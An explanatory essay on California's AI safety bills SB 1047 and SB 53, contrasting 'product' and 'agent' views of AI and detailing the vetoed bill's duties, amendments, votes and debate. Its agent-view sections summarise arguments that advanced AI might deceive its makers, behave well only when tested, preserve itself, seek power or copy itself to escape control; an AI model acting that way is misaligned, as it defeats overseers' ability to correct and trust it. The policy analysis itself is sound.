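# SB 1047, its veto and SB 53: how two views of AI competed in California law

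## Two views of advanced AI and the laws each suggests

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047 passed the Legislature at the end of August 2024. It would have imposed safety duties, enforceable through lawsuits, on the companies that train the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure.

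Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models" and took no account of whether they were used in a risky setting. But SB 53 also covers only large models, with the same threshold of 10^26 calculations during training, and it applies whether the model is used in a power grid or a homework app.

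Part of the answer may lie in how lawmakers and their advisers understood advanced AI. On the product view, AI is a tool, and its risks depend mainly on who uses it and for what. On the agent view, advanced AI may act on its own, deceive its makers or escape their control, so the system itself is a source of risk. Neither bill simply reflects one view, because people with opposite views of AI often want the same law.

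### How a California bill becomes law

A bill can start in either house of the Legislature, and "SB" marks one that began in the Senate. Committees amend it, and it needs a majority in both the Senate and the Assembly. The version both houses approve, called the enrolled text, goes to the governor, who normally has twelve days to act but gets about a month for bills that arrive at the end of a session. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. A signed bill receives a chapter number in the state's statutes, and its text is then called the "chaptered text".

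The governor can cut items of spending from a bill but otherwise has to accept or veto all of it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. They have 60 calendar days to do so, not counting joint recess (California State Assembly, 2024). No override has succeeded in more than forty years, so in practice supporters of a vetoed bill have to start again with a new one.

### Frontier models and training compute

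Both bills concern frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and then serve as the base for many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The report's examples for March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since overtaken them, but a statute's definition has to stay fixed.

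Both bills use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) applies this estimate to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is a little under 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below California's 10^26. At the same size, the model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

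A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and it tracks ability fairly well among models of similar design. But Osogami calls cutoffs such as 10^25 and 10^26 arbitrary, and Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary tools" that policymakers should be able to revise or replace.

### The product view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, stated the product view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as far-reaching as electricity and the internet. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future.

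They argue that AI affects society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build applications on it, and then people and institutions slowly change how they work to use those applications. Their later paper *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the central point that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Society can therefore intervene at many points, and the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than it seems.

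One of their cases is a sepsis-prediction tool made by the medical-records company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in its deployment context, the hospitals where it was used, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor had already spotted the problem.

They make a similar argument about deliberate misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because only the attacker's wider plan reveals the criminal purpose. They therefore want the main defenses to be downstream of the model, in email filters, browser protections and staff training.

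Narayanan and Kapoor call loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle it. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a machine with something important. They see deception by AI systems, some of which researchers have already observed, as an engineering problem, and say AI will also help people detect it.

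This view mostly suggests laws about how AI is used in each sector, plus what they call resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks from any source. They oppose licenses for building powerful models because licensing would concentrate the industry and create single points of failure. They also argue on principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give California's 2024 bill as an example. They write that some of its opponents were self-interested companies, but that many scholars also opposed it because the case for the bill failed to persuade anyone who did not already share its unstated premises.

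The argument is compatible with regulating AI. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that it does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself in a loop.

### The agent view

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, is among the best-known statements of the agent view. *Science* published it in May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Legislature. Its 25 authors include several of the most prominent researchers in the field. The paper starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals and act in the world with little supervision.

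They think the problem begins in training. Developers reward a system for a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn to satisfy the stand-in instead. Training also never covers every situation, so a system can behave well in training and then pursue something else when conditions change. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a harmless-looking goal can lead a system to preserve itself and seek power, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has resources.

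A system like that might copy itself across servers, as computer worms do, or exploit flaws in the software that banks and governments use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues think it might not need to, because competition could push companies and armies to hand decisions over to it and stop paying people to check them.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept that it is very hard to establish how likely these outcomes are. They base their case on the precautionary principle, under which a severe risk of unknown probability is a reason to evaluate before proceeding.

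The two camps disagree about how much good behavior proves. In the paperclip example, the robot misbehaves early, when little is at stake and someone is watching. A system that can recognize a test may behave well in those conditions, which would make a clean record weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can look inside the system, and that audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep it from gaining power even if its goals are wrong. Their opponents doubt that such limits will hold as AI becomes more capable. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks that estimates of what AI can't do will then be moot.

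If tests can mislead, waiting for harm in use is too late, and the law has to reach the developer earlier. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, go furthest. They argue that testing is unlikely to expose the danger in sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, so developers should not be permitted to build them at all. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues offer a longer and more moderate menu:

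- registration of frontier systems, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers
- outside auditors with deep access from the start of development
- "safety cases", in which the developer carries the burden of showing that risks are acceptable
- liability for harms that a developer could have foreseen and prevented
- government power to license or halt the most dangerous systems

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The plan would include slower research and more transparency from AI companies, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

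### Why the match is loose

People on both sides support transparency requirements. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* and the researcher Nicholas Carlini to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine *Asterisk*. The three forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything a person can are 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. All six nonetheless agreed that the law should make frontier developers disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate their systems and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. Support for a disclosure law like SB 53 is therefore poor evidence of which view of AI someone holds.

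A legislator can also support a rule aimed at models without believing that AI will escape human control. One who sees AI purely as a tool may still fear that it could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Since few companies train frontier models and millions of people use them, this legislator would see the developer as the obvious place to put the duty. Narayanan and Kapoor would call that a mistake, because they want bioweapon defenses at the point where people buy materials and equipment. But this disagreement is about where to guard against the misuse of a tool.

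The agent view does not require a compute threshold either. Osogami, who takes the risk of human extinction seriously, thinks training compute is the wrong measure because much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from the computation it does after training, while working on a task. He would regulate autonomy instead, by limiting how many consecutive actions an agent may take before a human has to intervene. Each time experience shows that runs of the permitted length carry very low risk, the limit would rise by one action.

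In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored "high-risk environments." This sounds like the product view, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust legal lists of high-risk fields. In insurance, for example, one system may decide claims while another only reads scanned forms, and a rule for the whole field treats them alike.

The product view can expose AI companies to lawsuits, though they might expect it to mean lighter regulation. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would classify AI systems as products so that injured people can sue. Parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car hurts a child, and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Senator Josh Hawley asks, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" According to a summary from the committee, the bill would make developers liable for defective design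 and failure to warn. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

Some laws combine the two approaches. The EU's AI Act began as product-safety law (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024) and sorts systems by use. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added a separate track for general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, reportedly a midpoint between rival demands for 10^24 and 10^26. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the older, use-based approach struggles with new systems because it assumes AI is a static artifact that affects the world only through human users.

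### Five questions for reading an AI statute

Since a law's general approach reveals so little, it helps to examine the parts of its text separately. The table lists five questions and applies them to a familiar case, the US federal requirement that new passenger cars have front airbags.

| Question | Possible answers in AI law | The airbag rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A kind of model, or a kind of use | A kind of vehicle, wherever people drive it |
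| Who bears the duty? | The developer, who trains the model, or the deployer, who puts it to use in a product or service | The manufacturer |
| Which harm does it name? | Misuse, accident or loss of control | Accident: injury in a crash |
| When does it apply? | Before training, before release or after harm | Before sale |
| What does it impose? | Disclosure, a duty of care, shutdown or liability | A safety standard, which the maker must certify that the car meets |

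A law can regulate a product and its maker even when nobody thinks the product has goals of its own. The airbag rule, for example, applies to cars however they are used, puts the duty on the manufacturer and takes effect before anyone is hurt. Speed limits instead govern how drivers use their cars, and car law needs both kinds of rule. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that in the early decades of the automobile, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. People later came to hold manufacturers responsible without changing their view of what a car is.

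The harm a statute names is much better evidence of the view of AI behind it than a trigger based on the model or a duty on the developer, both of which reveal little. Legislators have no reason to write loss of control into a law unless they think it is at least possible. The timing of a duty can also be revealing, especially if it applies while the model is still inside the company and has no customers. On the product view, there is little to regulate at that stage except the risk of theft, while on the agent view the model may already be dangerous.

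The obligations the law imposes are harder to match to one view. Liability appears both in Hawley's toy-car argument and on the list from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. Even a shutdown requirement is ambiguous, because factory machines have emergency stops and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend automatic circuit breakers for AI. Such a requirement points to the agent view only if the text also shows that the lawmakers expected the machine to resist or to act without being told to.

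## What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 placed most of its duties on the developers of covered models. Several of those duties began before training, so a company planning a large training run would first have had to work out whether the finished model would be covered. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if training it used more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company that spent $150 million on an inefficient run of 8 × 10^25 operations would have had no duties as a developer, and neither would one that reached 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million.

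A separate test would have applied to fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations and $120 million of computing, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $18 million at the same price per operation. A second company that spent $18 million on fine-tuning would therefore take on a developer's duties. If it spent only $12 million, it would use 2 × 10^25 operations, too few to meet the test. Its version would be a "covered model derivative," and the first company would still owe duties over it. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software would also have been derivatives.

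The bill counted a fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that if someone spent $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, the result was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This gap appears to be a drafting mistake. The original developer could still have been held responsible for harm caused with the copy, because the bill also counted harms that the original model had "materially enabled."

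Starting in 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had been trained with roughly a tenth of the compute set by the 10^26 threshold. Staff also warned that if a training run at that threshold came to cost less than $100 million and the models proved dangerous, the Legislature might have to change the cost threshold.

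### Critical harm

The safety duties all concerned critical harm. The bill defined this as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
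- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of similar severity

The bill set no minimum number for "mass casualties." The item on limited oversight also required that the model's conduct result in death, serious injury, or loss of or damage to property. The same conduct by a human had to be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the crime of soliciting or helping with such an offense. The drafters defined the model's conduct by reference to human crimes because a model cannot be convicted of one.

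This part of the definition is closest to the agent view, but it does not require the model to disobey anyone. If a criminal gave a model one instruction and left it to work alone for a week, the result would fit the wording as well as if the model had escaped its developer's control.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm caused by a larger piece of software that included the model, if the model had contributed nothing material to the danger. Earlier drafts went further and excluded any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that, under that wording, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife." The committee narrowed this exception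 to cover only harm from information.

### Before training

Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats," the security industry's term for skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, and to write and implement a safety and security protocol.

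A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. This limit was important for developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of putting a kill switch inside the model. The developer had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill left the developer to describe in the protocol when a shutdown would be called for, and it did not require proof that a shutdown would work against a model that was trying to avoid it. The requirement is therefore weak evidence of the agent view.

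The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, and a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The tests had to address changes people might make to the model after training, and the possibility that the model could help modify AI systems, or create another covered model, in a way that might lead to critical harm. The last requirement relates to one of the main concerns of the agent view, that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI.

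The bill would have required the company to make a senior employee responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. The company could have redacted trade secrets, confidential information and anything that would endanger the public, but the Attorney General could have asked for the full version.

### Before use or release

Another set of duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. These duties would have covered internal uses, such as having a new model write the developer's own software, even if the model had no outside customers.

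At that point the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable, so that investigators could tell which system was behind an attack.

The bill would have banned using or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer would have made this judgment itself, because the bill did not require a state body to approve models. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and a new one each year while the model remained in use.

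### Audits, incidents and whistleblowers

From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the developer would have had to publish the audit report with the same kinds of redaction as the protocol. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until a year later, so the first audits would have followed whatever counted as best practice among auditors.

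Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The clock started when they learned of the incident, or of facts that gave them good reason to believe one had occurred. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm through any of these:

- a covered model or derivative "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
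- theft, misappropriation, malicious use or accidental release of the model's weights, unauthorized access to them, or their escape
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including controls on modifying the model or a derivative
- unauthorized use of the model or a derivative to cause or materially enable a critical harm

The bill would have required developers to report some autonomous behavior even if nobody had misused the model and no damage had followed. For example, if a user asked a model to fix a bug and it also copied itself to an outside server, the developer would have had to report the copying if it made a critical harm more likely. An unwanted edit to a file would not have qualified. This provision is the hardest in the bill to explain on the product view, because it treats a model's unprompted actions as a warning sign.

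The whistleblower section would have protected employees who reported to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking its safety duties or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees could report such a risk even if the company had broken no law, and even if the model was too small to be covered. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

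SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that rent out computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the company would have had to identify the customer, ask about its plans and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

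The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and startups. A 14-member consortium would have designed the cluster, which would ideally have been based within the University of California. But this part of the bill would have taken effect only if the Legislature funded it in a budget.

### Who could sue, and for how much

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over violations. It would not have given injured people a new right to sue, but it would have preserved their rights under other laws. Employees could have asked a court for an injunction if a developer violated the whistleblower rules.

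In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been decisive. A developer could not have used contracts to shift its liability to customers, and a court could have disregarded a corporate structure set up to avoid liability.

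The largest penalties with a set limit could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. They applied only to violations from 2026 on that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety."

A developer might release the model that cost $120 million to train without the safeguards promised in its protocol. If nobody is hurt and no threat is imminent, the Attorney General can't collect a percentage penalty but can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop or to fix the problem. If the release creates an imminent threat, the developer could owe up to $12 million before any harm occurs, and up to $36 million for a later violation of that kind. This assumes the $120 million is the market price of the computing alone. If it includes $30 million in salaries,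 the computing cost is $90 million and the bill doesn't cover the model.

Twelve million dollars is 2.4 percent of the smallest financial loss that could count as a critical harm. After a disaster, damages would have been the larger threat to a developer. The Attorney General could have sought them along with punitive damages and legal fees, and the bill capped none of these.

### How the bill changed from February to August

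Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. That first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, meaning one that could enable a critical harm. A developer that could do so would have made a "positive safety determination" and been exempt from most of the duties. Other developers would have had to adopt safeguards and could not have begun training while an unreasonable risk remained.

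The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model that did not yet exist. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the demand was confusing. It removed the mechanism, by then called a "limited duty exemption," and amended the bill to require every developer of a covered model to assess the risks. It also removed the ban on starting a risky training run.

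The same rewrite removed two of the most direct statements of the agent view. The February ban had applied if "an individual, or the covered model itself," might use the dangerous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Another clause had required developers to make sure that neither the model nor its users could remove or bypass the safeguards. The committee's published reasons for the rewrite were clarity and workability, and its analysis approvingly quoted a warning about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems." The deletions are therefore poor evidence that legislators had changed their minds about AI, but the final text was less explicit than the first in describing the model as a possible adversary.

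The largest remaining changes came in August, and the table compares the first text with the last.

| Provision | Introduced in February | Passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar ability; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, with a separate fine-tuning test |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
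| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
| False certifications | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability |
| Third-party audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the new regulator | Published with redactions |
| Percentage penalties | Available without harm | Only after harm or for an imminent threat |

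"Reasonable assurance" concerned the result, because the protocol had to give grounds for confidence that the developer would not produce a dangerous model or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. "Reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct, so a company that tests as thoroughly as a prudent firm would has a much better defense if the model still turns out to have a hidden ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, gave this as the reason for the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, noting that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers can't foresee every harm.

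The new wording also brought the bill closer to existing law. California already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had noted in April. SB 1047 would mostly have added specific duties that applied before anyone was hurt.

The Frontier Model Division would have issued safety guidance, reviewed developers' certifications and advised the Attorney General, but it would not have licensed models. The August amendments gave three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing guidance and writing the rules for auditors. They also expanded the Board of Frontier Models, which the June amendments had created to supervise the Division, from five members to nine.

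The August amendments limited penalties before harm but loosened the limits on injunctions, so Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) was only partly right to list narrower enforcement before harm among the changes. The February text allowed injunctions, and orders to delete a model, only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but did not apply that condition to its percentage penalties. The final text applied the condition to penalties and left injunctions to California's ordinary rules. According to Calvin, those rules require a threat of irreparable injury, a bar that is "high but reachable when truly necessary." The amendments also removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion orders, although a court could still grant any other relief it thought appropriate.

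The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote in Tech Policy Press that the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. The bill's loss of a dedicated regulator and of penalties for dangerous carelessness caught before it caused harm supports that complaint. But the final version was also stricter in places. It had no exemption, made audits compulsory and would have let the public read the protocols. The June draft had required an auditor's certificate before release, starting in 2028. The final version dropped the certificate but required the first audits two years earlier.

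### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Two Assembly committees then approved it, by 8 to 0 on June 18 and 9 to 1 on July 2. The full Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

These final counts are official, but press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office give slightly different ones, 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the amendments had met several of the industry's objections. The Senate's final total was above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six votes short.

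### The five questions applied to SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered AI models based on the amount of computing used to train them and what that computing cost, regardless of the context in which they were deployed.

SB 1047 would have placed its main duties on developers and smaller ones on the operators of large computing clusters. A business that merely deployed someone else's model would have had none.

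SB 1047 mainly addresses misuse, but it also covers harm from a model acting with little supervision. Its opening findings mention only the risk that people might use AI "to create novel threats to public safety and security," such as weapons of mass destruction. The agent view appears later, in the definition of critical harm, which covers crimes without a human perpetrator, and the definition of a safety incident, which covers behavior that no user requested.

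SB 1047 would have applied from before training until after release. The duties that would have begun with internal use fit the agent view better than the product view.

SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, enforceable through lawsuits, and required disclosure, audits and the ability to shut the model down. It would also have banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its intended purpose.

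## The arguments for and against SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047 passed the Legislature by wide margins, but it sharply divided the people who build and study AI. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. In a joint statement after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they counted among their allies more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women.

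Many of those employees worked for companies that opposed the bill. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, names Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator also opposed it. So did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and eight California Democrats in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

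### Should a developer answer for what others do with its model?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, thought the bill was wrong to make the builders of AI models responsible for preventing their misuse. In *Blenders versus bombs or why California's proposed AI law is bad for everyone*, he distinguishes technologies, which are tools with many uses, from applications, which put a tool to one particular use. An electric motor, for example, is a technology that can be used in a blender or a bomb. Ng considered it practically impossible for the builder of a large AI model to ensure that nobody would use it to cause, say, $500 million of damage.

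Ng had also told the US Senate that he preferred to regulate applications because people can say what they want from a particular one. Medical devices, for example, should be safe, and underwriting software should not discriminate. It is much harder to say what outcome the law should require of a model that can do thousands of different things.

Other opponents wanted the law to punish misuse. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its allies argued in a joint letter to Newsom that legislators could hold "bad actors directly responsible." But this remedy is weaker for larger harms. Someone who causes a thousand deaths can't compensate the families, and prison may not deter a terrorist who expects to die.

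In a July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the AI company Anthropic (2024) argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But it said a developer can train an AI model not to help plan an attack.

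The laptop and the motor are almost the same example, so the disagreement is about whether an AI model resembles them. That depends partly on how well a model can recognize a dangerous request. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example suggests that it often can't. Their point is weaker when someone asks a model for help making a pathogen, which is suspicious in almost any setting, than when someone asks it to find flaws in software, which security staff do every day.

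Starting with the developer is also practical. A hospital that rents access to a model can check how well the model summarizes patient records, but it usually can't retrain the model and has no reason to test whether the model can explain how to make nerve gas. The developer can run that test and retrain the model once for all its customers.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that developers can't predict every use of their models. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm ...* (2024), she wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with whoever misused the model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms, not predictions of every use.

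Li's account also leaves out existing negligence law. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused an injury. If the injury resulted from someone else's crime, the claim is harder to win, but it can succeed when the crime was foreseeable. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door after several break-ins may have to compensate a tenant attacked by the next burglar. No court had decided how these rules applied to a developer whose model was used to help carry out a mass attack.

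Developers therefore faced possible liability for misuse with or without SB 1047. The bill would have added specific duties but not strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) cited this as one sign that the bill was modest.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight members of Congress, proposed defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a different way, through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar proposal for bioweapons. Such controls could have worked alongside SB 1047 but would do little about cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

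### Would the bill deter open-weight models?

Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and modify them. Meta was the best-known American company doing this in 2024, with its Llama models. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, warned that the bill would kill open-source AI, and Fortune (2024) listed him in July among the bill's leading critics. Meta told Wiener that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that Meta and IBM launched, predicted that under the bill startups would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones.

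Li accepted that universities' own models fell below the bill's thresholds, but argued that academic research would still suffer if big companies stopped releasing open models. Computer science students learn by studying these models, and few universities can afford to train large ones.

The shutdown requirement covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in June. Li and Representative Zoe Lofgren both misread the requirement when they objected to it. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer could "pull the plug at any time."

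Liability was a better reason for concern. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger spends $50,000 removing its safeguards, and a criminal uses the altered copy for a cyberattack that costs $600 million. The company would not automatically be liable, but a court might ask whether a careful developer would have released a model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. If the company had only sold access to the model, it could have watched for misuse and closed the customer's account, but it can't take back weights it has published.

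The August amendments helped open-weight developers in some ways, mainly by replacing reasonable assurance with reasonable care and limiting penalties before harm occurred. But the new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning mostly protected smaller companies that adapt someone else's model. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice pointed out that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than that on fine-tuning, but Anthropic's July letter describes fine-tuning on that scale as rare. The original developer remained responsible if someone removed a model's safeguards for less.

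Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on deep learning, did not deny that the bill would make some releases harder. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) gave the example of an open model that people were widely using to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of service prohibited this, but nobody could recall the model. He wrote that developers of much more capable open models would need more than a line in their terms of service to comply with SB 1047.

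The remaining disagreement was about whether society should discourage the release of a very capable open model. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report in which the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open models without restricting them for the time being. SB 1047 was roughly compatible with that advice for existing models, since even Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released that month, fell below the bill's threshold.

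Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that Californians could still download a model published in another state. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so a developer that still did business there could not have avoided it by moving to Texas. But the bill would not have covered a foreign developer that did no business in the state.

### Were the harms hypothetical?

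The eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom on August 15. Besides Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, the signers were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. In passages Roll Call quotes, they describe methods for reducing AI's risks as "still in their infancy" and the bill as skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks." Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed the bill and called it "well-intentioned but ill informed."

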